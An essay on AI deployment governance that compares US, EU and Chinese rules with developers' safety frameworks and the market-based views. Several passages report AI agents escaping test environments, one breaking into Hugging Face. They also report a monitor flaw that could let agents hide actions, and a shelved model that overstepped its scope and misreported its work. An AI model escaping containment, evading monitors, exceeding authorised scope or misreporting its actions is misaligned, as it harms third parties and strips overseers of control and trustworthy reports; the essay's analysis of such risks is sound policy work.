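# Who should decide on AI deployment, who decides now, and how the answer depends on the risks

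## What a deployment decision is and who makes it in 2026

The governance of AI deployment concerns who may build, deploy, restrict or withdraw a powerful AI system. Deployment covers any step that makes a system available for use, whether to the public, to selected customers or to the developer's own staff. The systems are mostly frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China.

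People disagree about who should decide on AI deployment. Some would leave the decision to developers. Others would give it to users, markets and courts, to a regulator that can refuse a release, to national security officials, to the public, or to an international body that might ban certain systems. Part of the disagreement comes from treating deployment as a single act. It involves several decisions between a model's training and its retirement, and different parties can control different ones.

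### From training to withdrawal

The chain begins with training, in which a developer uses huge amounts of data to adjust a model's parameters (its weights). The developer can stop a training run or delete the result, so this step can be undone as long as no copy has left the company.

Internal deployment usually follows. Staff use the new model to write code, run experiments or test its limits, often before outsiders know it exists. The company can switch the model off at any time, but it cannot undo what the model has already done. *Hugging-Face-Hack*, an article in the German outlet Hardwareluxx, describes a July 2026 OpenAI evaluation in which an agent, a model that carries out many-step tasks on its own, found an unknown flaw in a piece of network software. The agent used the flaw to get from its closed test environment onto the open internet, and broke into the production systems of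 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Because the harm came from a test inside the company, no rule about public release would have prevented it.

Staged release gives access to a small group first and widens it as evidence comes in. General release opens the model to anyone who signs up. In both cases, the model normally runs on servers the developer controls, so the developer can cut access quickly. In June 2026, for example, the US government ordered Anthropic to shut foreign nationals out of two of its models, and the company switched both off for everyone at once. But withdrawing a model becomes more disruptive over time, because customers build products and routines that depend on it.

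Publishing open weights is the only deployment step that nobody can reverse. Anyone can then download the weights, run the model and alter it, for instance by removing its safeguards, and neither the developer nor a court can recall the copies. Withdrawal, the last step in deployment, affects only the copies that the developer can still switch off.

### Six decision rights

A decision right is a power over one of these steps. The six that matter for AI are the rights to start a deployment, inspect the system, set conditions on its use, refuse it, withdraw it, and claim compensation for harm.

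A new medicine shows how different parties can hold these powers. In the United States, a pharmaceutical company decides whether to develop the drug and whether to seek approval. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration, the federal medicines regulator, review the trial data and visit the factories. The agency sets the conditions of use (which patients, what dose, what warnings) and can refuse to approve the drug. After launch, either the company or the agency can take it off the market. A patient harmed by the drug can sue the manufacturer without anyone's permission. People arguing about who "decides" on medicines would make no progress if they treated these powers as one, and the same is true of AI.

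The rights also differ in when they are useful. The right to withdraw a model gives strong control if the model runs only on company servers but is useless once its weights are public, so control over open-weight models depends almost entirely on who can refuse release beforehand. A prior-approval rule gives a named body this power by barring the developer from releasing the system until the body agrees.

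### The United States

The Center for AI Policy complained in an advocacy piece, *Should Big Tech Determine if AI Is Safe?* (2024), that no US official could forbid the release of an unsafe model. This is still true under federal statute. Slaughter and May report in *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) that no single comprehensive federal law governs AI, and that the White House's framework for reviewing frontier models before release is voluntary. Officials have found other ways to intervene, as the June order to Anthropic showed, and bills pending in Congress would create new ones.

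The states have done more. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, a company's own policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state's emergency services office about serious safety incidents and their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The attorney general can seek fines of up to a million dollars per violation, but the act gives no official the power to block a model's release.

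*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends this design as a way to gather evidence under uncertainty. Companies have much of the expertise, so they choose their own practices and disclose the results, while public bodies check the claims. The report does not present SB 53 as sufficient, and it recommends that California strengthen its evaluation capacity and incident reporting. Readers may want to consider that contributors and advisers to the report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the disclosures.

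New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped that clause and, like California's SB 53, relies on published frameworks and incident reports. According to Singer and colleagues, Illinois also modeled its law on SB 53, so Illinois's SB 315 is a disclosure and verification law that gives nobody the power to block a release.

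Two other California bills deal with those who check AI models. In its 2025 text, SB 813 has the attorney general license private bodies to certify models, and gives developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to enrol with the state. Neither text lets anyone stop a release, because certification under SB 813 is voluntary and AB 1405 gives auditors no power over a model's release.

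### The European Union

EU law contains an explicit power to take a general-purpose AI model off the market. The AI Act has placed duties on providers of these models since August 2025, and on 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce those duties through its AI Office. According to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, and must assess and mitigate its systemic risks. They do not have to wait for the Commission's consent.

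Four articles, in the consolidated text that the Commission publishes, set out what it can do:

- Article 91 lets it request documents and information.
- Under Article 92 the AI Office can evaluate a model, and the Commission can appoint independent experts for the work and request access, source code included.
- Under Article 93 the Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, mitigate a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also make a provider's own commitments binding.
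- Article 101 provides for fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. Evaluators may get access to the weights and to everything the provider's own employees can access. Even before opening formal proceedings, the Commission can also order interim measures under Article 5(3) that keep a model from reaching the market. This is the closest thing in the three jurisdictions to an emergency power written for frontier models. The Commission can use it only if the case is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and if it makes a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act. Danger alone is therefore not enough, but since the Act obliges developers of the most advanced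 models to mitigate systemic risks, an infringement may not be hard to allege against a model that looks dangerous.

So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests in late August 2026 (on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). Some concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on the market, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president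 in charge, admitted the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

Whether the Act covers those incidents is disputed. It generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Hardwareluxx reports that specialists think this exemption puts the incidents outside the Act, while a Commission official holds that the Act can apply when a model breaks out and affects the EU market. If the specialists are correct, the right to inspect is weakest at the stage where the Hugging Face attack began. Staffing is also a problem. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that oversees the most capable models as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller.

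EU legislators have decided in advance to ban one category of AI system. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may place on the EU market, or use there, a system that generates child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. Offenders risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. The Brussels Times reports in *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) that individuals can also enforce the ban directly in court.

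### China

China comes closest to requiring prior approval, but only for services offered to the public. Article 2 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisional Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress translation, 2023). An earlier draft would have required the assessment for every provider.

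These rules remain in force, and regulators have since built a two-track procedure on them. *外资企业大模型落地中国* (Jincheng Tongda & Neal, November 2026), a law firm's guide for foreign companies, explains that a service with its own model goes through a full filing with the cyberspace authorities, while an application that only calls a model already on file goes through a lighter registration with the local office. Such an application must then display the model's name and its filing or registration number. The authorities accept a filing only if the service meets the conditions, so the procedure works much like a licence even though the law calls it a filing. Foreign services that reach the Chinese public without complying face technical blocking under Article 20.

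In China, providers carry out the safety assessment themselves and submit a report with their filing, under AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, a translated government text. The assessment concentrates on whether a chatbot gives the public illegal or "unhealthy" content, so it would reveal little about whether an agent can break out of a test environment. Chinese regulators have started to address agents separately. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports a May 2026 policy that requires developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. It also reports that a mandatory national standard is still being drafted.

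Open weights may soon need a licence as well, more to protect intellectual property and state security than to prevent accidents. In October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export licences for the core technology of large models, including weights. The rule would cover models that took at least $10^{26}$ computing operations to train, have at least two trillion parameters, or rank among the world's ten best on some measure. Exporters had to register from the day of the announcement. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) points out that the draft excludes technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final. It is not yet clear when putting weights online counts as an export.

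People harmed by AI can sue in the United States, the EU and China, but the rules differ. American claimants rely mainly on state tort law. In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *China Newsletter* (2026) reports that China's Supreme People's Court told judges in September 2026 to ask whether the defendant was at fault unless a statute provides otherwise.

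| Right | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The developer | The developer, which must notify the Commission of the most advanced models | The developer for research and internal use; public services that fall under Article 17 need a filing first |
| Inspect | Whomever the developer admits; state offices receive reports | The AI Office and its experts (Articles 91 and 92) | Providers assess themselves and submit the report to the cyberspace authorities |
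| Set conditions | The developer, through its own safety framework | The Commission (Article 93) | The cyberspace authorities and other ministries, through rules and standards |
| Refuse | No body with a general statutory power; the federal executive has improvised | The Commission, in urgent cases (Article 5(3) of Regulation 2026/1755); legislators, for banned categories | The cyberspace authorities, by not accepting a filing |
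| Withdraw | The developer; the executive, through export controls | The developer; the Commission (Article 93) | The provider; the cyberspace authorities, by suspending or blocking a service |
| Claim compensation | Injured people, mainly under state tort law | Injured people, in national courts | Injured people, usually on proof of fault |

These AI rules do not require a developer in any of the three jurisdictions to get permission to train a frontier model or use it internally. European and Californian law require developers to give some notice of what they do at that stage, while China's filing rules do not apply to it. How serious this gap is depends on which dangers one thinks are real.

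### Four risks, and whose actions cause them

Four arguments for catastrophic risk recur in the debate. One is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its developers and users and they cannot stop or correct it. Those who fear this argue that developers shape a system's aims only indirectly, through training, so a very capable system could end up with aims nobody chose and the means to pursue them. Another is catastrophic misuse, in which people use AI to cause mass harm, chiefly through biological weapons or cyberattacks. Such attacks have been rare so far because few people have the necessary expertise. A capable model could supply it to millions of users, and only a few of them would need to want to cause mass harm.

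Power concentration means that a small group uses AI to gain or keep control that others can no longer check. Rulers and executives have always depended on soldiers, officials and employees who might refuse an order, and AI could replace those workers. Gradual disempowerment means that people slowly lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, without anyone seizing power. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and consent, and the argument is that they would serve people less as they needed these less.

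*TASRA*, by the computer scientists Critch and Russell (2023), offers a way to connect such risks to possible deciders. It sorts large-scale harms from AI by accountability into six types, based on whose actions led to the harm, whether those actors formed a single body, and whether they acted deliberately. The method comes from fault-tree analysis, in which safety engineers start from a failure and branch on its possible causes until every case is covered. Critch and Russell concede that a complete scheme can still be useless, such as one that sorts risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number. Most of their illustrations are invented stories, so the scheme doesn't show how likely any type of harm is. It is useful here because it identifies who would be responsible for a harm, and whoever that is would be a poor choice to decide alone whether to risk it.

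In their first type, diffusion of responsibility, no single actor is to blame for the harm. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many firms interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. Their fictional example is a "production web" of fully automated companies that trade mostly with one another, outcompete firms that keep human staff, and end up consuming resources that people need to live. This scenario is close to gradual disempowerment. A regulator that examined each model before release might pass them all and miss the harm, so Critch and Russell call for one or more institutions to watch how automated systems interact worldwide. They leave open whether the public, government agencies, an international organisation or a professional body should do this.

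A deployment by a single, well-meaning developer can still have larger or worse effects than the developer expected. In one story, a chatbot for personal advice does well in a six-month trial, and its developer then releases a version that anyone can download. Groups of friends hear the same suggestion to get away from what stresses them, and they leave jobs and colleges together. The trial had not recruited groups of friends, so the evidence from that staged release did not apply to the downloadable version, which nobody could recall. The Hugging Face attack arguably fits this pattern too, as do many accounts of loss of control. Such a developer would want to correct the fault, so leaving the decision with it is at least defensible if somebody finds the fault in time.

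Wilful indifference, where a company has reason to suspect harm but carries on because the product makes money, is a harder case for that position. In the story, an employee brings in outside auditors, but the system is too opaque for them to reach a conclusion and no rule requires the company to make it intelligible, so the audit ends with no finding of fault. The right to inspect the system achieved nothing without a right to set conditions. Anyone who thinks frontier developers are, or could become, companies like this has a reason to find disclosure laws like SB 53 too weak.

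The last two types, weaponization by criminals and by states, are deliberate. Weaponization by criminals matches catastrophic misuse, and the rights that matter for preventing it are those over access, above all the right to refuse the release of open weights. A national government with police and intelligence services looks like a natural holder of those rights. With weaponization by states, however, the government itself may be the source of the danger, so people have reason to fear giving it the sole say.

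Power concentration fits the scheme least well. A government that turns AI on its own population falls under state weaponization, but a company or political faction might gain unchecked control without breaking any law, through a product that works as its makers intended. The developer, the government, or both could be responsible, so neither could safely hold the right to start or refuse a deployment unless a third party could inspect and overrule it.

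## The case for letting developers decide

In the United States, developers already hold most of the rights over deployment. The first argument for leaving those rights with them is that they know their models best. The people who trained a model have watched it through thousands of tests and know which safeguards they tried and which failed, while an outsider starts with none of this knowledge. Rules written in advance also become outdated quickly, even when experts write them. Earlier editions of Anthropic's safety policy listed the exact controls that each level of capability would require, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops such lists for future models because the company considers them too rigid. A legislature would have taken much longer to make that change.

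Developers can also act fast. A company that sees a model misbehave can stop the run the same day, without a hearing or a vote. The European Commission has to find, on initial evidence, that the company has broken the rules before it can act.

Another argument is that developers own what they build. They paid for the computers and the staff, and in most industries a company may sell what it has made unless somebody shows good reason to forbid it. If a developer is reckless, its customers can leave, and so can its researchers, since rivals are eager to hire them. Anthropic gives its staff some means of spotting and reporting recklessness. At least 200 employees see its unredacted risk reports, any employee can report a breach of the policy anonymously, and the company promises not to use contracts to stop former employees from raising safety concerns.

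These arguments differ in strength. Developers almost certainly know their models best, but this is a better reason to consult them than to give them the last word. Medicines regulators rely on manufacturers' trial data and still decide for themselves. Ownership gives a company a much stronger claim against people who want to take its product than against bystanders whom the product might harm. The threat of losing business may also be weaker than it sounds. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November, four months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody knows, however, what investors would have paid without the breach.

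### How a safety framework works

A safety framework starts from capability thresholds, the points at which a model becomes able to do something dangerous. Anthropic has four:

- The model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons.
- It can stand in for the few world-class specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind.
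- It has enough access and independence to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely.
- It can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include AI's own work.

In Anthropic's example of doubling, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, so the effective scale of AI training grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two years' progress in one year would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81. In July 2026 the company added that the threshold is not met if AI is speeding up research a great deal but other factors are slowing it down, so that the overall pace stays the same. This fits the threshold's purpose, which is to catch runaway acceleration, but it also means that the company being measured decides what counts as meeting it.

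OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. None of Anthropic's four thresholds is about cyberattacks. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), a model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems with no human involved, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

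The developer then tests the model against the thresholds, and the results can be hard to interpret. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the automated-research threshold then in force. Anthropic (2026) admits in the policy's version history that ruling out such a crossing was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. In a 2024 review on the same page, the company found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Such omissions can make a model look safer than it is, though Anthropic thought the effect was probably small.

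A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards. For the lowest weapons threshold, Anthropic uses classifiers (separate models that screen conversations and block dangerous ones), vets the users it exempts from them, pays people who find ways around them, and protects the weights against theft. Under OpenAI's rule for Critical models, the company must have safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model, and must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. On that wording, work can resume once the safeguards are specified, even if they are not yet in place. OpenAI did more than this for GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical. It isolated the model more strictly, monitored its full reasoning, and added an alignment evaluation (a check on whether the model acts as its developers intend) that could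 block internal use.

### Who signs off, and who appoints them

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy, make the final decision. Both must approve, so either can in principle refuse. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in the company, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it only if the company's case depends heavily on the marginal risk argument, that its model adds little to the danger other developers' models already pose.

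Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs its consent to the choice of reviewers. Its greatest power is indirect, through the board, which can replace the chief executive. When Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, it gave the trustees the right to elect a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. The trustees choose their own successors. They cannot veto changes to the policy, because the board approves those changes and only has to consult the trustees.

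At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of staff reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can overrule them. The foundation, a non-profit, controls the company and appoints its directors, and its board fills its own vacancies. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a commitment that this committee could halt a release even if the company's risk thresholds allowed it. No other body in either company has such a clear right to refuse. It is less clear how often the committee uses this right. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before it goes to customers, but says only that the advisory group "may" review these decisions and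 that the committee may oversee them.

The last step is publication. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and must disclose where it has deleted material from the public version. It must get an outside review only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the deletions are serious, or when the trust asks for one. Both companies keep separate documents for their legal duties, such as those under California's SB 53. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. A company could therefore break some of its voluntary promises without breaking the law.

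### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

A company that writes its own framework can also change it. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, regardless of what anyone else did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes the original version as a commitment to pause if the safeguards for the next level of capability were not ready in time.

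Anthropic dropped this pledge on 24 February 2026. It argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one careful company stopped and the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

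Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both limited to models past the automated-research threshold. If it has a clear lead, it will delay, but the promise holds only while the lead lasts. If all its leading competitors can show that they have catastrophic risk under control, it will wait until it matches them. Neither promise covers a close race against careless rivals, which was Anthropic's stated reason for the change. In such a race the company may go ahead, but if it relies on the marginal-risk argument, it has to explain this publicly and get the approval of the board and the trust.

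In April Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought best, as any company can. The July edition keeps the same conditional promises. People who think pausing alone achieves nothing may find the new policy more honest than the old one. But it gives outsiders much less reason than the old pledge did to expect Anthropic to stop even when stopping is expensive. OpenAI had already moved in this direction. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had released a similar one.

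In its policy, Anthropic describes third-party governance as probably the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry, and it does not claim that developers should have the final say permanently. Under third-party governance, outsiders would decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

### Profit and restraint

The main objection to leaving the decision with developers is that they profit from a release and answer to investors, while other people bear much of the risk. This can distort a decision even if the company estimates the risk correctly. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion expects to make $20 billion from a new model, which will also bring its users $30 billion in benefits. There is a 1% chance that the model will cause $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, twice the total benefit,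 so society should expect a net loss from the release. But the company can't lose more than the $1 trillion it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $10 billion, and it can still expect a net gain of at least $10 billion.

Executives' own estimates of the danger strengthen the objection. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told AP that building superintelligence at such odds is like playing Russian roulette. Amodei can reply that others would build it if Anthropic stopped. That may justify Anthropic's work, but it doesn't explain why a few companies should be the ones to accept such a risk for everyone else.

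Developers can answer that they did hold models back in 2026. Anthropic did not release its frontier model Claude Mythos Preview to the general public. Fortune (2026) reported in June that only a small group of trusted partners, such as large technology companies and banks, had access, and that Anthropic was adding another 150 organisations. Anthropic gave up sales to the public, though it could still sell to some of the customers most able to pay.

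After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its defences. It held back a large run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, until 28 August. In the meantime, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. In the same weeks, Anthropic insisted that its own safeguards were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies may have been right about their own models, but no outside body was responsible for checking. By November both had said it would make sense to pace development.

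OpenAI released Astra in September, first to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers due to get access within days. It kept the most powerful cyber features for a small group of trusted testers, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported.

Later that month a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their closed environments. They found several ways to reach the internet, which the company then closed, and training resumed on 1 October without internet access. The pause led to real repairs, but outsiders could not confirm all of OpenAI's fixes.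 The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had reviewed OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year and found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

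The best evidence for letting developers decide is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it had cancelled the release because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Bloomberg, the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what it had done. No US law required OpenAI to cancel the release. But a model that oversteps its instructions and reports badly on its work is also a worse product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to cancel it too. OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later, on 17 November, days before Anthropic's planned stock-market debut.

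In October OpenAI had also released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that it rates Critical in cybersecurity, to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users and to outside developers. Terra cost half as much as the model it replaced. Until April 2025 OpenAI had promised not to release anything above "medium" risk. The two ratings are not directly comparable, because the old one measured the risk left after safeguards, while Critical describes what a model can do. OpenAI says Terra has the protections it built for Astra. But less than two months after it first rated a model Critical, the company was selling one to a mass market, largely on its own judgement that those protections were enough.

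Developers therefore do sometimes hold back models they could sell. We can't tell from this record whether they do so often enough, because the public hears about the models that a company admits to holding back but has no list of releases that a more cautious decision-maker would have refused. OpenAI's training pauses came after things had gone wrong and lasted days or weeks. Politicians were also threatening regulation at the time, which gave the company another reason to look careful. No leading developer is yet known to have given up a year of sales, or its competitive position, for safety.

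### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring. President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023, when models were far less capable.

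Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

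Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that these layers should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An outside auditor may find faults that the company's own staff missed or preferred not to report, but much depends on who the auditor is. Each company hires its own. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government does not appoint one and that the signatories have not agreed on a single method of testing. Anthropic's policy is stricter for outside reviewers of its risk reports, who may have no financial interest in the company and should not depend entirely on AI developers for their income.

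The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. This is legally risky because competitors who agree on how to run their businesses can break antitrust law. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development.

The accord had no deadlines at first, but the companies and the administration agreed to some on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have their board committees review compliance, also by 31 January.

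The accord sets no penalty for a company that misses these dates or fails an audit. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the findings or delay releasing a model until it has fixed any faults. Duball describes the accord as a self-regulatory framework in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops. Until then, the auditor can inspect a model, but the company decides whether to release it.

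## The case for leaving it to users, markets and courts

A court can make a company pay for the damage a release causes, even where nobody could have stopped the release. Some people think that lawsuits, customer choice and existing rules in fields such as medicine are enough, and that no one should have a general right to block a release. Developers would decide what to offer, but customers could turn it down and each field's regulator could forbid particular uses.

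On this view, a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, most of which its developer can't foresee. If many people try it, the good uses spread, and the bad ones lead to complaints, lost customers and lawsuits. An official who refuses a release never learns what people would have done with the model. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, would let people build and use what he calls "Boring AI" without asking permission, and would reserve intervention for proven risks from the most powerful systems. He wants AI laws to lapse on a set date unless legislators renew them. One of his examples is state proposals to make companion chatbots remind users, as often as every hour, that they are using an AI tool. Nobody knows whether the reminders would work, and users might learn to ignore all warnings.

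Trial and error suits a question like that one because a bad rule or a bad chatbot does limited damage before people discover the problem. It works less well for catastrophic risks, since the proof Frazier asks for might come only when a catastrophe happens.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, set out the best-known version of this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building products and adopting those products, and argue that each has its own speed limits. A model can improve quickly, but a hospital that wants to use it still has to change its routines, train its staff and satisfy its regulators.

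In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it, so society has many places to intervene between a new capability and its effects. Doctors are one of their examples. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Those doctors still answer to malpractice law and professional codes, and regulators control medical devices. These checks apply whichever model a doctor uses and whoever approved its release. The survey figures are too old to show how fast doctors are adopting AI now, but the argument about existing checks doesn't depend on them.

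A review in Jotwell, where legal scholars discuss one another's work, points out that this argument does not extend to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes. Someone who holds the view could therefore support the EU's ban on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

Slow adoption offers little protection against misuse, because an attacker can use AI without the organisational changes that a hospital would have to make. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their May 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson had argued that AI's dangers justify extraordinary measures, including limits on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that have not yet happened, burdens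 companies for what other people might do with their products, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They don't rule such measures out, but they want a stronger justification for each of these features.

Their main objection to limiting access is that the limits won't last. Controls on nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to make and hide. The core techniques of AI are widely known, and by their estimate rivals match the best models within months. To stop a capability from spreading, a government would therefore have to require licenses for open weights, then perhaps for paid access to models on company servers, and tighten the rules with each advance. They compare this with American export controls on encryption software, which the courts and the executive eventually rolled back. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping.

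They would rather invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Against cyberattacks, this includes paying people who report flaws and using AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids. Against biological attacks, it includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, since an attacker with the knowledge still needs supplies, equipment and practical skill. These defences help whether or not the attacker used AI.

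But somebody has to build the defences, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has done little to build them. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while the executive alone can order restrictions on a few companies. A weak government may also be bad at licensing models, but its failure to protect hospitals makes each release more dangerous, which seriously weakens the case for leaving releases alone.

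### The argument for open access

Some people go further and want everyone to have the most capable models. Howard, in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), argues that licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably fail or backfire, partly by concentrating power. He would support open-source development so that society as a whole can study the most powerful models and work out how to counter their harms. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), draw on the history of technology to argue that its greatest risks come from the people who control it.

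Computer security offers some support for this case. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that these programs helped defenders more than attackers, because defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems. They also recall a period in the early internet when fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Defenders caught up only after attacks had done damage.

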